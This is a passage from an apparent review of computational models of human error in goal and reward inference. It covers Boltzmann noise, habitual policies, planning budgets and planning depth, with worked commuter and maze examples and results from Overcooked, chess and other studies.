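Studying people's own mistakes is harder because their actions alone are ambiguous. A player who keeps pushing an object in a game may be testing what it does, carrying out a solution or acting on a false belief. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 64 people to think aloud while playing puzzle games without instructions, so the players had to discover both the rules and the aim of each game.

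Liu and colleagues also sort errors into three kinds. A planning error is an attempt that fails to achieve the player's aim, and an execution error is pressing something other than what the player meant to press. These resemble the mistakes of plan and action in the gem puzzle. The third kind is a false belief about the rules, which the 2021 model leaves out because its agent always knows how the world works. Liu and colleagues have no category for a confused goal, though they did record when players were unsure what the goal was.

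In 144 playthroughs, the players voiced only 15 firm but wrong conclusions about the rules, and they later corrected 11 of them. All the playthroughs ended in success, however, so the data leave out any mistake that made a player give up or run out of time. Players often explored without a particular hypothesis, and an observer who knew the rules and saw only the moves might mistake such exploration for a series of slips.

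### The exponential on top of a limited search

Alanqary and colleagues also objected that nobody could compute all the values action noise uses, since just eight blocks allow about 400,000 arrangements. This objection applies more to the method than to the model. They computed values only for the arrangements in the trajectories, and an observer could presumably do something similar.

Several of the same researchers soon returned to plain Boltzmann action noise in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*. Participants read short descriptions of a game show and judged which trophy a player wanted, and the model's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs. But the players in these descriptions behave sensibly. In one description, Alice walks four steps south, past a silver trophy and towards a bronze one, and people conclude that she wants the bronze. The high correlation shows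 that action noise works well when there are no mistakes to explain.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, describes an assistant that infers which gem a person wants from what the person does and says. The assistant models the person as *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* does, by applying the Boltzmann formula to costs estimated by a limited search. It can also infer β along with the goal.

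In the corridor with two locked doors, someone at the first eastern door who hasn't noticed the second thinks that the gem is four steps away and that turning back would make the trip two steps longer. At β = 1, the formula gives opening the door a probability of 0.88 with these mistaken step counts and practically zero with the true ones.

The combination is also easier to compute than the 2021 model. The search itself contains no randomness, so a program can calculate the exact probability of every action under every goal without having to infer which of many possible searches the person carried out. Computation time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, the size of the search and the number of steps.

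These models return to the exponential but still assume that people don't know the true value of their options, which was the main point in dispute. Bad plans come from mistaken cost estimates, and slips come from β. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis still describes the approach as robust to mistakes caused by limited planning.

The newer model also no longer represents confused goals. If the size of the search is fixed, everyone who wants the same gem misjudges the same doors, whereas the earlier model allowed for a person who plans carefully on one occasion and carelessly on the next.

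The word-guessing results in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* challenge the 2021 claims more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried search limits between 5 and 500, and higher limits matched people's guesses better. A search guided towards the goal by a heuristic, as in the 2021 model, matched slightly worse than one that spread out evenly in all directions. The researchers suggest that when there are many possible goals, observers may not picture the details of another person's search.

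As the search grows, the estimated costs approach the true ones and the model reduces to ordinary action noise. The fits therefore favour a model close to the one the group had criticised. But these trajectories tested how people think of possible words, including cases where the first few moves suggest the wrong one. They did not focus on bad plans, so the experiment had little chance of revealing the advantage of a short-sighted planner.

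### One exponential for the plan and another for the movement

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* treats plans and actions separately and applies the Boltzmann formula to each. A robot watches a person do a task one to three times and then has to do the same task in a new setting. A vision-language model proposes possible intentions, such as putting the utensils in the pot in order of size. A planner then scores how rational the demonstration would have been under each intention.

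The model assumes that the person chooses a plan, such as moving the mug straight to the coaster, and then a particular movement that carries it out. Leaving aside how often the planner proposes each movement, the formulas are

P(movement | plan) ∝ exp(−β₁ × cost of the movement)

P(plan) ∝ exp(−β₂ × F(plan)), where F(plan) = −(1/β₁) ln Z

Here Z is the average of exp(−β₁ × cost) over the movements the planner proposes, and failed movements contribute zero to the average. A low F means a large share of the ways to carry out the plan have a low cost.

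For example, suppose one movement in ten succeeds under plan A, at a cost of 1, while every movement succeeds under plan B, at a cost of 2. At β₁ = 1, F is 3.3 for plan A and 2 for plan B. If β₂ is also 1, the person chooses plan B 79% of the time, although plan A contains the lowest-cost movement. This preference for flexibility is deliberate here, whereas the Boltzmann path model produces it by accident. Because Z is an average and not a sum, a second identical way of moving adds nothing to a plan's value, though identical plans would still count separately.

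With two rationality parameters, the model can describe someone who plans carelessly but carries out plans accurately, or the reverse. It also avoids one of the main objections to action noise, because a long detour requires only one unlikely choice of plan, not a series of unlikely actions.

But it assumes that people judge plans by their true costs, and it considers only plans that work. Its scoring procedure gives zero probability to any intention that the demonstration did not fulfil, so it would rule out the red gem as the goal of the agent that locked itself out. That suits a robot that learns from successful demonstrations, but Boltzmann noise was meant to replace this assumption of perfect behaviour.

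In simulated tasks about where to put objects, the robot succeeded in new settings 59% of the time after three demonstrations when it used the scoring, compared with 22% when the vision-language model relied only on its own reasoning. On four tasks with a real arm, the rates were 57% and 10%. These comparisons show that it's useful to ask whether a demonstration was rational, but they don't test the two exponentials against another model of mistakes.

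The same division appears in a recent model of how people understand one another's movements. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) applies the Boltzmann formula to whole plans for stacking blocks or crossing an obstacle course, so that plans requiring less energy are more probable. A separate source of noise affects where a hand puts a block or where a foot lands. Errors of movement therefore don't depend on β, much like the slips in the gem puzzle.

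Shah and colleagues found that this model matched people's judgments better than several simple rules, a vision-language model, and a version of the model without gravity and collisions. The results hardly changed when they varied the rationality parameter. Their evidence therefore supports the model's account of bodies and objects, but does little to show how noisy people expect one another's choices to be.

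## The commuter and the cooks: mistakes that repeat

The limited planner in the gem puzzle draws a new budget for every search, so a person's past bad plans don't help the observer predict the next one. Real people are more consistent. Someone who has taken the slow road to work all week will probably take it again on Monday. Laidlaw and Dragan based a model of mistakes on this consistency and tested it on people cooking soup in a video game.

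### Four days on route A

Their example is a commuter with three routes to the office. Route A is worth 4 points, route B is the shortest and worth 5, and route C is worth 1. An observer who knows these values watches the commuter take route A four days in a row and has to predict the route on the fifth day.

At β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the routes weights of e⁴, e⁵ and e¹, or 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7. The probabilities are therefore 27% for A, 72% for B and 1% for C. The probability of taking route A four days in a row is 0.27⁴, or about 0.5%. Even after this unlikely run, the model's forecast for the fifth day is still 72% for B, and it would be the same after forty days on route A.

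The forecast never changes because the model makes each action independent of earlier ones, given the state. The commuter starts from the same front door every morning, so the state is the same, and the observer already knows the values. An observer who is unsure of β could lower their estimate of it, but this would hardly help, because the probability of A is at most 36% at any β, and B remains more likely than A at every β above zero.

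### Choosing a policy instead of a path

Laidlaw and Dragan assume that the person in effect draws a whole policy and then keeps to it:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following the policy π, and the distribution is called the Boltzmann policy distribution. For the commuter, a policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each route. Some policies take A almost every day and others mix the routes. Always taking A earns only one point less per trip than the best policy, so that policy still has a fair amount of probability.

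The observer uses this distribution as a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. For each day the commuter takes route A, the observer multiplies each policy's weight by that policy's probability of taking A. After four such days, the weight of a policy that takes A 90% of the time has been multiplied by 0.66, and the weight of one that takes A 30% of the time by 0.008. The forecast for the next day is the average probability of A over the updated distribution.

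The table shows these forecasts at β = 1, assuming J is the average reward per trip and the prior over policies is uniform.

| Days on route A so far | Boltzmann formula: A next | Boltzmann policy distribution: A next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 35% |
| 1 | 27% | 52% |
| 2 | 27% | 62% |
| 3 | 27% | 68% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% |

Under the new model, the four days on route A have a probability of 7.7%, more than 15 times as high as before. But its forecast for the first day is vaguer, with only 46% on B and as much as 19% on C, because many of the possible policies are close to random.

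The forecasts also depend on how many trips J covers. A bad habit loses a point every time it recurs, so the more trips J covers, the less probable the habit is from the start. The forecast of A for the fifth day falls to 48% if J is the total for ten trips, and to 5% if it is the total for a hundred. Lowering β in proportion restores the 73%, so a β that suits one time horizon won't suit another.

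### How consistent people are

The distribution also needs a base measure, the weight each policy has before its reward is taken into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use a separate Dirichlet distribution in each state, a standard way to assign probabilities to sets of probabilities. Its concentration parameter α controls how consistent people are. At α = 1 all policies have equal weight, as in the table. A lower α favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, and a higher α favours policies that spread probability evenly across actions.

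Leaving rewards aside, a commuter who has taken route A on the first four days takes it on the fifth with probability (4 + α)/(4 + 3α). This is 91% at α = 0.2, 71% at α = 1 and 41% at α = 10. Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2 in the cooking game, where it predicted people's moves better than α = 1 did.

Actions in one state can also help predict actions in another. The base measure treats the states separately, but the reward connects them, because an action may increase the reward only if the policy follows it up properly later.

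### Approximating the distribution

The commuter's policies can be drawn as points in a triangle. A cooking game has too many states to add up all the policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a latent vector, which is a list of random numbers, and outputs a probability for each action. The vector stays fixed throughout a game, so each vector represents one simulated person with their own habits.

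They first tried this in a small grid world where the agent carries apples from a tree to a basket and has to walk round an obstacle. Two random numbers were enough. After training, one controlled which way the agent went round the obstacle to reach the tree, and the other controlled which way it came back. For the cooking game they used 1,000 random numbers.

Training maximises the sum of two terms:

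average of βJ(π) + entropy of the distribution over policies

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can increase the first term. Without the second, every latent vector would produce much the same good policy. The entropy is too hard to calculate directly, but it equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base measure. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

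A second network, called the discriminator, estimates this divergence. It takes short samples of play as input and learns to give high scores to policies from the first network and low scores to policies drawn from the base measure. A perfect discriminator would give each policy π a score of ln(q(π)/p(π)), where q is the policy's probability under the first network and p is its probability under the base measure. The average of these scores over the first network's policies equals the divergence. Training penalises the first network for high scores, which keeps its policies varied.

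To predict a person's next move, the observer should work out which latent vectors fit the moves so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried doing this with a separate bell curve for each number in the vector, but that was slow and couldn't represent two different explanations at once. Their better method predicts moves without working out the vectors. They drew 50,000 policies, recorded one game played by each, and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict each move from all the earlier ones. This needs no data from people if the reward is known.

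In the apple world, each simulated person had a usual way round the obstacle and took it between 50% and 100% of the time. The new model predicted all of them better than the Boltzmann path model did, including those who chose at random. None of them turned back halfway. The new model learned this from their moves, while the Boltzmann path model continued to give turning back some probability.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

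For real behaviour, they used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version to study teamwork between people and machines, and described it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, use whatever is in front of them, or stay put. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online.

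Laidlaw and Dragan used three of the kitchens. One is so cramped that players keep bumping into each other, one is a ring that players must coordinate to move around, and one is divided so that neither player can serve a soup alone. Each game lasted about three minutes. In each kitchen, they measured how well several models predicted a person's next move from the game so far.

Neither the Boltzmann model nor a model of an optimal player predicted moves better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution, with the transformer, predicted them nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recordings of other people in the same kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan show a situation from each kitchen that recurs several times in one game, and the player makes the same poor move each time. The Boltzmann policy distribution comes to predict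 that move, while the Boltzmann model keeps predicting a better one.

Much of the Boltzmann model's failure comes from steps on which people stayed put. A three-minute game has about 1,200 steps, and people did nothing on most of them. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these steps out, the Boltzmann model did better, though it was still behind. They also tried a version of their own model that ignored the reward and assumed random habits. On all steps together it did about as well as the best models, because it soon learned to predict that people would stay put, but it did badly on the steps where people acted. The full model was slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning on those steps. The reward therefore helps predict what people do when they act, even if they act imperfectly.

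Laidlaw and Dragan also set β to 10 for both models, rather than to the value that fits people best, because noisier players scored almost nothing in the game. Fitting β to the recordings might have improved the Boltzmann predictions, but it could not have made them depend on a player's earlier moves.

### Working with a partner

A machine that predicts people well should also work better with them. Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial cooks to work with each model of a person, then paired them with a simulated partner, a network cloned from held-out recordings. The cooks trained with the Boltzmann model tended to do poorly. Those trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens and came close to cooks trained with a cloned model.

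Surprisingly, it made little difference whether these cooks could remember their partner's earlier moves. Memory should have helped if the benefit came from learning a partner's habits during the game. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest this may be because policies with memory are harder to train. Another possible reason is that the simulated partner had no single person's habits to learn, because it was cloned from many people's games and looked only at the current state.

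Simulated partners are an imperfect substitute for people. Carroll and colleagues found that cooks trained with a cloned human worked better with others than cooks trained only with copies of themselves, but this advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated partner. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found that the cloned players covered only a narrow range of the ways people play.

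A more recent paper, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), trained assistants to help someone build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. It compared eight models of the builder, using 18 recorded games by five real people. The table shows four of the models. Cross entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to people's actual moves, so lower is better.

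| Model of the builder | Cross entropy when building alone | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward, with Boltzmann-like noise | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained for reward, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning plus search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The game has over 20,000 possible actions. If the logarithms are natural, guessing uniformly over 20,000 actions would give a cross entropy of 9.9, so the Boltzmann-like model did worse than uniform guessing. It builds far faster than people do and gives very little probability to many of the moves they make.

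Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a cloned model predicted people better when it could use earlier moves as well as the current state. They note that one person's behaviour can depend on what happened before, and that earlier moves reveal how skilled a player is. Both effects contradict the assumption of independence. The Boltzmann policy distribution was not among the eight models, so the study doesn't show whether it would work in a game of this size.

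The model that combined cloning with search seemed to produce the best assistants. Real players rated one of these assistants 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant.

### Habit or preference?

One objection to the commuter example is that someone who takes route A four days in a row may like it, so the observer should revise the reward instead of the model of mistakes. Suppose route A passes a good bakery and is worth 6. The ordinary Boltzmann formula then gives it a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵ + e¹), or 73%. This matches the policy distribution's forecast, which was based on an assumed habit.

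Laidlaw and Dragan exclude this explanation by assuming that the observer knows the reward and cannot update it. That assumption is reasonable in a cooking game with a published score, but an observer who is trying to learn what the commuter wants cannot make it, because the habit and the liking produce the same trips. An observer who wants to help needs to tell them apart, since moving the commuter to route B would gain a point if route A is a habit and lose a point if the commuter likes it.

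Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether route A is worth 4 or 6. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, the odds after four days on route A are 56 to 1 in favour of 6, and each further day on that route multiplies them by 2.7. Under the policy distribution, with the same settings as in the first table, the odds after four days are only 2 to 1. They never exceed 3.2 to 1, however long the commuter keeps to route A, because a fixed habit would explain any number of repetitions.

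The Boltzmann observer is therefore far too confident if the commuter has a habit, while the other observer learns little even if the commuter really likes the bakery. Separating rewards from errors always requires some further assumption or evidence, which a better forecast of the next trip doesn't provide.

Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work. They argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone, and they expect their model to do better. Their results support the criticism of the Boltzmann model but don't show that their own model infers rewards more accurately. The commuter's trips suggest that whether it does may depend on how often people's repeated choices are mistakes.

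Yu and colleagues apply the obvious reply to Overcooked. They assume that a person maximises a hidden reward that may differ from the score, for example because the person prefers cooking tomatoes to onions. They prove that any fixed policy is a rational choice under some hidden reward. As with the taxi routes, a reward of zero for everything would do, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Still, it means that behaviour alone can't refute the assumption as long as the person keeps to one policy.

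They generated training partners with randomly chosen preferences for events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. In one kitchen, onion soup was quicker to make, but a scripted partner kept putting tomatoes in the pot. The cook trained with these varied partners scored 278 points with the scripted one, while cooks trained by three other methods scored between 16 and 23. In a study with 60 volunteers, people also preferred this cook as a partner.

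The artificial cook built by Yu and colleagues always maximises the game's score and uses the hidden reward only to anticipate its partner, so they did not need to decide whether the tomato cook was making a mistake. Anyone building an assistant that adopts the inferred reward as its own goal would have to decide whether the behaviour behind that reward was a mistake.

### Repeating the last choice

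A simpler model of habit adds a bonus for repeating the previous action. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a) + b), with b included only for the action taken last time

A positive b favours repetition and a negative b favours switching. The program estimates b together with the agent's preferences, so it doesn't have to attribute every repeated choice to a preference.

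For the commuter at β = 1, a bonus of 2 for repeating the previous day's route gives a 73% probability of taking route A again after a day on it, exactly as if route A were worth 6. But roadworks that force the commuter onto route B for a day could distinguish the two explanations. The next day, someone with this bonus stays on B with probability 95%, while someone who likes route A returns to it with probability 73%. This test works only if the habit is to repeat the last choice, because a commuter with a fixed policy of taking route A would also return to it.

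Abels and colleagues applied their model to language models playing games about shared resources. Estimating the players' preferences and behaviour together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning. This isn't evidence about people, but *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* reports a similar pattern in human players. In that 2025 study, the rational choice was to contribute nothing, yet most people changed their contribution only slightly between rounds, and some kept making poor choices.

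*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that robots that assist people could model a person as acting from habit with some probability and otherwise choosing by the Boltzmann formula.

### Letting rationality vary

A smaller repair keeps the Boltzmann path model but replaces the constant β with a function of the state. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes

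P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

where r(s) is the reward in state s and the sum runs over the states on the path. The idea is that people may be skilled in some situations and clumsy in others.

As with a constant β, behaviour depends only on the product of rationality and reward. With recordings of only one person, the program can't determine which function is the reward, so Lerner needs recordings of several people who share one reward but differ in skill.

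The formula also doesn't quite describe clumsiness. A low β(s) shrinks the reward for being in a state, so it affects whether people go there. It doesn't make their choices there more random, because those depend on the rewards of later states. If β were 1 along route A and 0.5 along route B, the commuter would be more likely to take A, but a low enough reward for route B would have the same effect. Errors can be more common in some states, but once β(s) is fixed, they are independent from one visit to the next.

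Lerner planned to compare this model with the Boltzmann policy distribution on the Overcooked recordings but did not run the experiment. The only result comes from a preliminary check in a grid world, where the method recovered the settings of simulated agents that followed the model exactly.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β from choice to choice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and the method lowers β for suspect choices so that they count for less.

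In the main test, three quarters of the simulated choices favoured the biased answer. The language model trained with a varying β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and under 2% after training with any fixed β. These errors are systematic, and a model trained with a fixed β learns them as preferences.

The varying β works because the judge brings in outside knowledge of which choices are mistakes, knowledge that the commuter's observer lacks. For kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. Where the judge did little better than chance, the gain was at most one point.

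## Mazes and chess: mistakes that depend on how hard the search is

People make more mistakes when the right choice is hard to find, so an observer who has no judge to identify the mistakes still has a weaker clue to where they are. A driver is more likely to miss the best route across an unfamiliar city than the best way round one block, even if either mistake would add the same few minutes. Jacob and colleagues based a model of mistakes on this idea and tested it on simulated walkers in mazes, a guessing game with colours, and online chess.

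### Two mazes with the same values

In their example, a walker can go to a blue star or an orange star. In one maze the walker heads for the orange star, and so presumably prefers it. In another maze the orange star is worth as much and is as far away as in the first, but the way to it is harder to find, and the walker goes to the blue star.

Boltzmann action noise depends only on the true values, which are the same in both mazes, so the walker heads for the orange star with the same probability p in each. The probability of choosing orange in the easy maze and blue in the hard one is then p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter for any rewards and any β. If the walker visits each maze ten times and makes these choices every time, the probability of this record under the model is at most one in a million.

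A walker who can look only a few steps ahead would behave like this every time, because the search finds the orange star in the easy maze and misses it in the hard one. The example therefore violates the assumption that error rates depend only on value gaps. An observer who saw only the hard maze and assumed the walker had searched it fully would conclude that the walker prefers blue. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an observer who knew the walker's limits could instead help by offering a hint at the start, such as "move right".

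### Adding up over possible budgets

They call their method a latent inference budget model. "Latent" means that nobody observes the planning budget, which the program has to infer along with the reward. At each step, the person draws a budget b from a distribution with settings η, searches that far and then acts. The observer sees only the action and adds up over the budgets that could have led to it:

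P(a|s) = Σ p(b|η) π(a|s,R,b)

The sum runs over all budgets b, and π(a|s,R,b) is the probability that someone with reward R takes action a after a search of size b. The program looks for the reward, and for the settings η of each person or group, that best explain all the recorded actions together.

Suppose a search has to go 4 steps deep to find the orange star in the easy maze and 12 steps deep in the hard one. A walker who has found the orange star heads for it 90% of the time, and one who hasn't goes to the blue star 90% of the time. If search budgets of 2, 6 and 20 steps are equally likely, the probability of choosing orange in the easy maze is 0.63, the probability of choosing blue in the hard maze is also 0.63, and the probability of both is 0.40. The fit therefore puts all the weight on a budget of 6, which raises the probability of both choices to 0.81.

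Unlike the observer in the gem puzzle, this program learns the distribution of budgets, so a person's bad plans help to predict the next one. The errors are still independent once η is known, because each step has a new draw. But if the distribution puts nearly all its weight on one small budget, the walker will overlook the same exits on every visit.

The program can compute the whole sum from one search, instead of running a separate search for every budget, if the search is an anytime algorithm. Such an algorithm can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth, and at each depth the program can record what the walker would do if the search stopped there, which gives all 20 terms of the sum.

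### Five artificial walkers

The mazes in the first test had five exits, each with its own reward. The simulated walkers estimated how good a square was with a formula that ignores walls:

V(s) = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢRᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of exit i and dᵢ is the number of rows and columns between the square and that exit. For each possible first step, the walker looked for the best square it could reach in b steps. It then applied the Boltzmann formula to these estimates to choose its first step.

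As printed, the formula gives a valuable exit less weight than a poor one at the same distance. On a square three steps from an exit worth 1 and three steps from an exit worth 2, the estimate is 1.05, so the walker almost ignores the better exit. At an exit, the distance is zero and the estimate is close to the exit's real reward, so a walker whose search reaches the better exit recognises it.

Jacob and colleagues simulated walkers with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and recovered them almost perfectly. When they fitted a Boltzmann model to the same walkers, the inferred β did not differ significantly between a walker who looked one step ahead and one who looked twenty. The budget model predicted 44% of the walkers' next steps, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model, 16% for a model with a fixed budget of 20 and 5% for a model that did not search.

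These figures are weak evidence against Boltzmann noise. The walkers were generated by the same model that scored best in the comparison, and the paper presents the mazes as a teaching example. A random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time, so the other three models all did worse than guessing, which the paper does not explain. The Boltzmann model was also at a disadvantage because it valued a step by the reward of the exit at the end of the route, with no penalty for walking. If walkers can turn back, almost any first step can still lead to the best exit, so the directions have similar values under this model. A version with a penalty per step, like the one in the corridor, would have made the comparison fairer.

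The paper suggests that the winning model's remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of the rewards. Some errors were unavoidable because the walkers chose partly at random. But if the suggestion is right, an observer can know exactly how someone plans, recover their budget, and still be unsure which exit they wanted.

### Colours and chess

The other two tests used records of real people. In the colour game, a speaker sees three colours and describes one of them so a listener can pick it out. A speaker might call a shade "purple" when it is among greens, but "blue" when a more typical purple is beside it. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will understand the word.

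The records covered 46,994 rounds. A model that took every word literally identified the speaker's colour 83.3% of the time. When fitted separately for each level of player skill, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When fitted separately for each level of difficulty, they were right 82.7% and 83.5% of the time. The budgets did not clearly improve prediction, but they were easier to interpret than the Boltzmann parameter. The fitted budgets indicated that speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and that the weakest players always spoke literally.

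For chess, the search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones. The search starts from the predictions of a neural network that Jacob and colleagues trained on about six million moves from the website Lichess. The budget is the number of positions the search examines. The rival model fixes the length of the search and varies how closely it follows the network's predictions. Neither model is Boltzmann action noise, so this test cannot show that a budget model is better than a Boltzmann noise model.

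The researchers grouped players in three ways and gave each model separate settings for each group. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted a player's next move.

| What varies between groups | Grouped by player's rating | Grouped by opponent's rating | Grouped by time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on first impressions | 43.77% | 43.84% | 43.61% |
| Planning budget | 44.17% | 44.17% | 44.15% |

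The lead of 0.4 percentage points in the first column is about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. All three columns use the same moves, so their agreement adds little evidence. First impressions alone predicted 42.06% of moves and a fixed search of 100 positions predicted 43.64%, so most of the improvement came from including any search.

The inferred budgets increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, from games of under half a minute to games of 25 minutes or more. The program had no prior information about which groups ought to search longer, so this pattern supports treating the budget as a measure of thinking. But every group shared the same neural network, so a strong player who recognises a good position at a glance would get a larger inferred budget even without searching for longer.

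### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game to separate these two kinds of skill. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The paper's model scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches ahead from the moves that score best. It also leaves out some features at random, to represent lapses of attention. Planning depth is the length of the line of play that the model rates as best for both sides.

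When fitted to 40 players separately, the model predicted 40.8% of their moves in positions not used for the fitting. The size of the model's search also correlated with how long players thought (0.35), and in a separate experiment the squares it considered correlated with where players looked (0.54). Both correlations require data beyond the moves themselves, and both suggest that players carry out something like this search.

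Thirty people then played five sessions over several days. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move in total. They gained 90 rating points on average, of which, by the model's estimate, 36 came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer oversights. Their judgment of which features matter did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth and oversights improved in the same way, but judgment of features improved too. A model in which people differ only in their planning budget would therefore count much of the reduction in oversights as longer search.

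Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned about 0.6 of a move deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

The estimated depths, between four and six moves, are higher than players' own reports and some earlier findings. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute this to the model planning later moves only loosely and often continuing to search after its choice is settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths, but depth still increases with practice. The estimates are therefore better for comparing people than for measuring how far ahead each person looked. They also come from people with hours of practice. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses the same search, at a depth of about five, to represent an expert, and contrasts it with a simpler model for people new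 to a game.

What people find during a search also affects when they stop. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six boxes. Each box had two ways out, and every move won or lost points. The volunteers had to find the best sequence of two to eight moves. The largest gain was 140 points, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group.

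In the group where the largest loss was 140, one of the best sequences always avoided that loss, so people could stop searching when they reached it without earning less. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through the largest loss to a bigger gain. People in these groups were just as likely to stop searching when they reached the loss, and they earned less as a result.

A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices, and the best model predicted 91%. The best model stops searching with one probability after a large loss and with a lower probability after any other outcome. It is also more likely to choose moves to boxes that have led to gains in the past. On the last move of a sequence, for example, people who could either gain or lose 20 points chose the loss about 40% of the time, because it led to a box from which they could have reached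 the largest gain with more moves left.

Huys and colleagues also observed something very similar to the two mazes. When people had three moves to make, they would accept a large loss to reach the gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a sequence of five, people tended to avoid the loss, even though the values were identical and only the amount of search differed.

Stopping a search at a loss can easily look like a strong dislike of losing. If a loss of 100 points is followed by a gain of 140, someone who stops searching at the loss values the pair at −100 instead of +40. An observer who assumes that the person looked at both would have to count the loss as −240 to explain the same choice. The two explanations predict different choices when the loss is the last move of a sequence, because then there is nothing after it to overlook. The researchers found some real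 dislike of losses, with people weighing the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but the tendency to stop at a loss remained after they allowed for this.

People can also plan further ahead when a problem requires it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 puzzles on their phones. Players had 60 seconds to draw a path through all the gems on a grid without using any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, but in others that led to a dead end, and a planner had to consider up to eight gems at once.

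They compared the path each person drew before first turning back with the paths of eight simulated planners, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, the planner that best matched people's behaviour looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzles required. The analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 puzzles, and they may have been unusually willing to think. A single budget per person would be too simple for these people at least, since they planned one gem ahead in some puzzles and five or more in others.

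### Foresight that changes with the situation

A recent method lets planning depth vary in this way while it learns a reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, make three assumptions. A person has one reward, which is the same however far ahead they look. At any moment they add up that reward over a limited number of steps, h, and rely on a learned estimate for everything later. And how far they look depends on the state they are in. The probability of an action is then

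P(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) π_h(a|s)

where π_h is the policy of a planner with depth h. This resembles the sum over budgets, except that the weights now depend on the situation.

The program first learns the reward and the planners together. It trains one network to distinguish a person's recorded actions from the planners' actions, and that network's output provides the reward for training the planners. The program then holds both the reward and the planners fixed and learns which depths best explain what the person did in each state.

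Kim and colleagues used recordings from two games. In one, 52 people crossed a series of roads on foot within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every car. Both games had five possible actions. The planners searched 2 to 10 steps ahead for the pedestrians and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) ahead for the drivers. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on maps and traffic not used in the fitting.

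The table gives the share of actions that each model predicted correctly, followed by its cross entropy, for which lower is again better.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, with no depth limit | 54.9% / 15.67 | 62.9% / 4.42 |
| One depth throughout | 61.0% / 2.11 | 65.4% / 2.68 |
| Several depths, in fixed proportions within a game | 61.7% / 1.66 | 67.5% / 1.74 |
| Several depths, depending on the state | 64.7% / 1.58 | 71.8% / 1.51 |
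| Imitation, with no reward | 68.9% / 0.95 | 79.4% / 0.62 |
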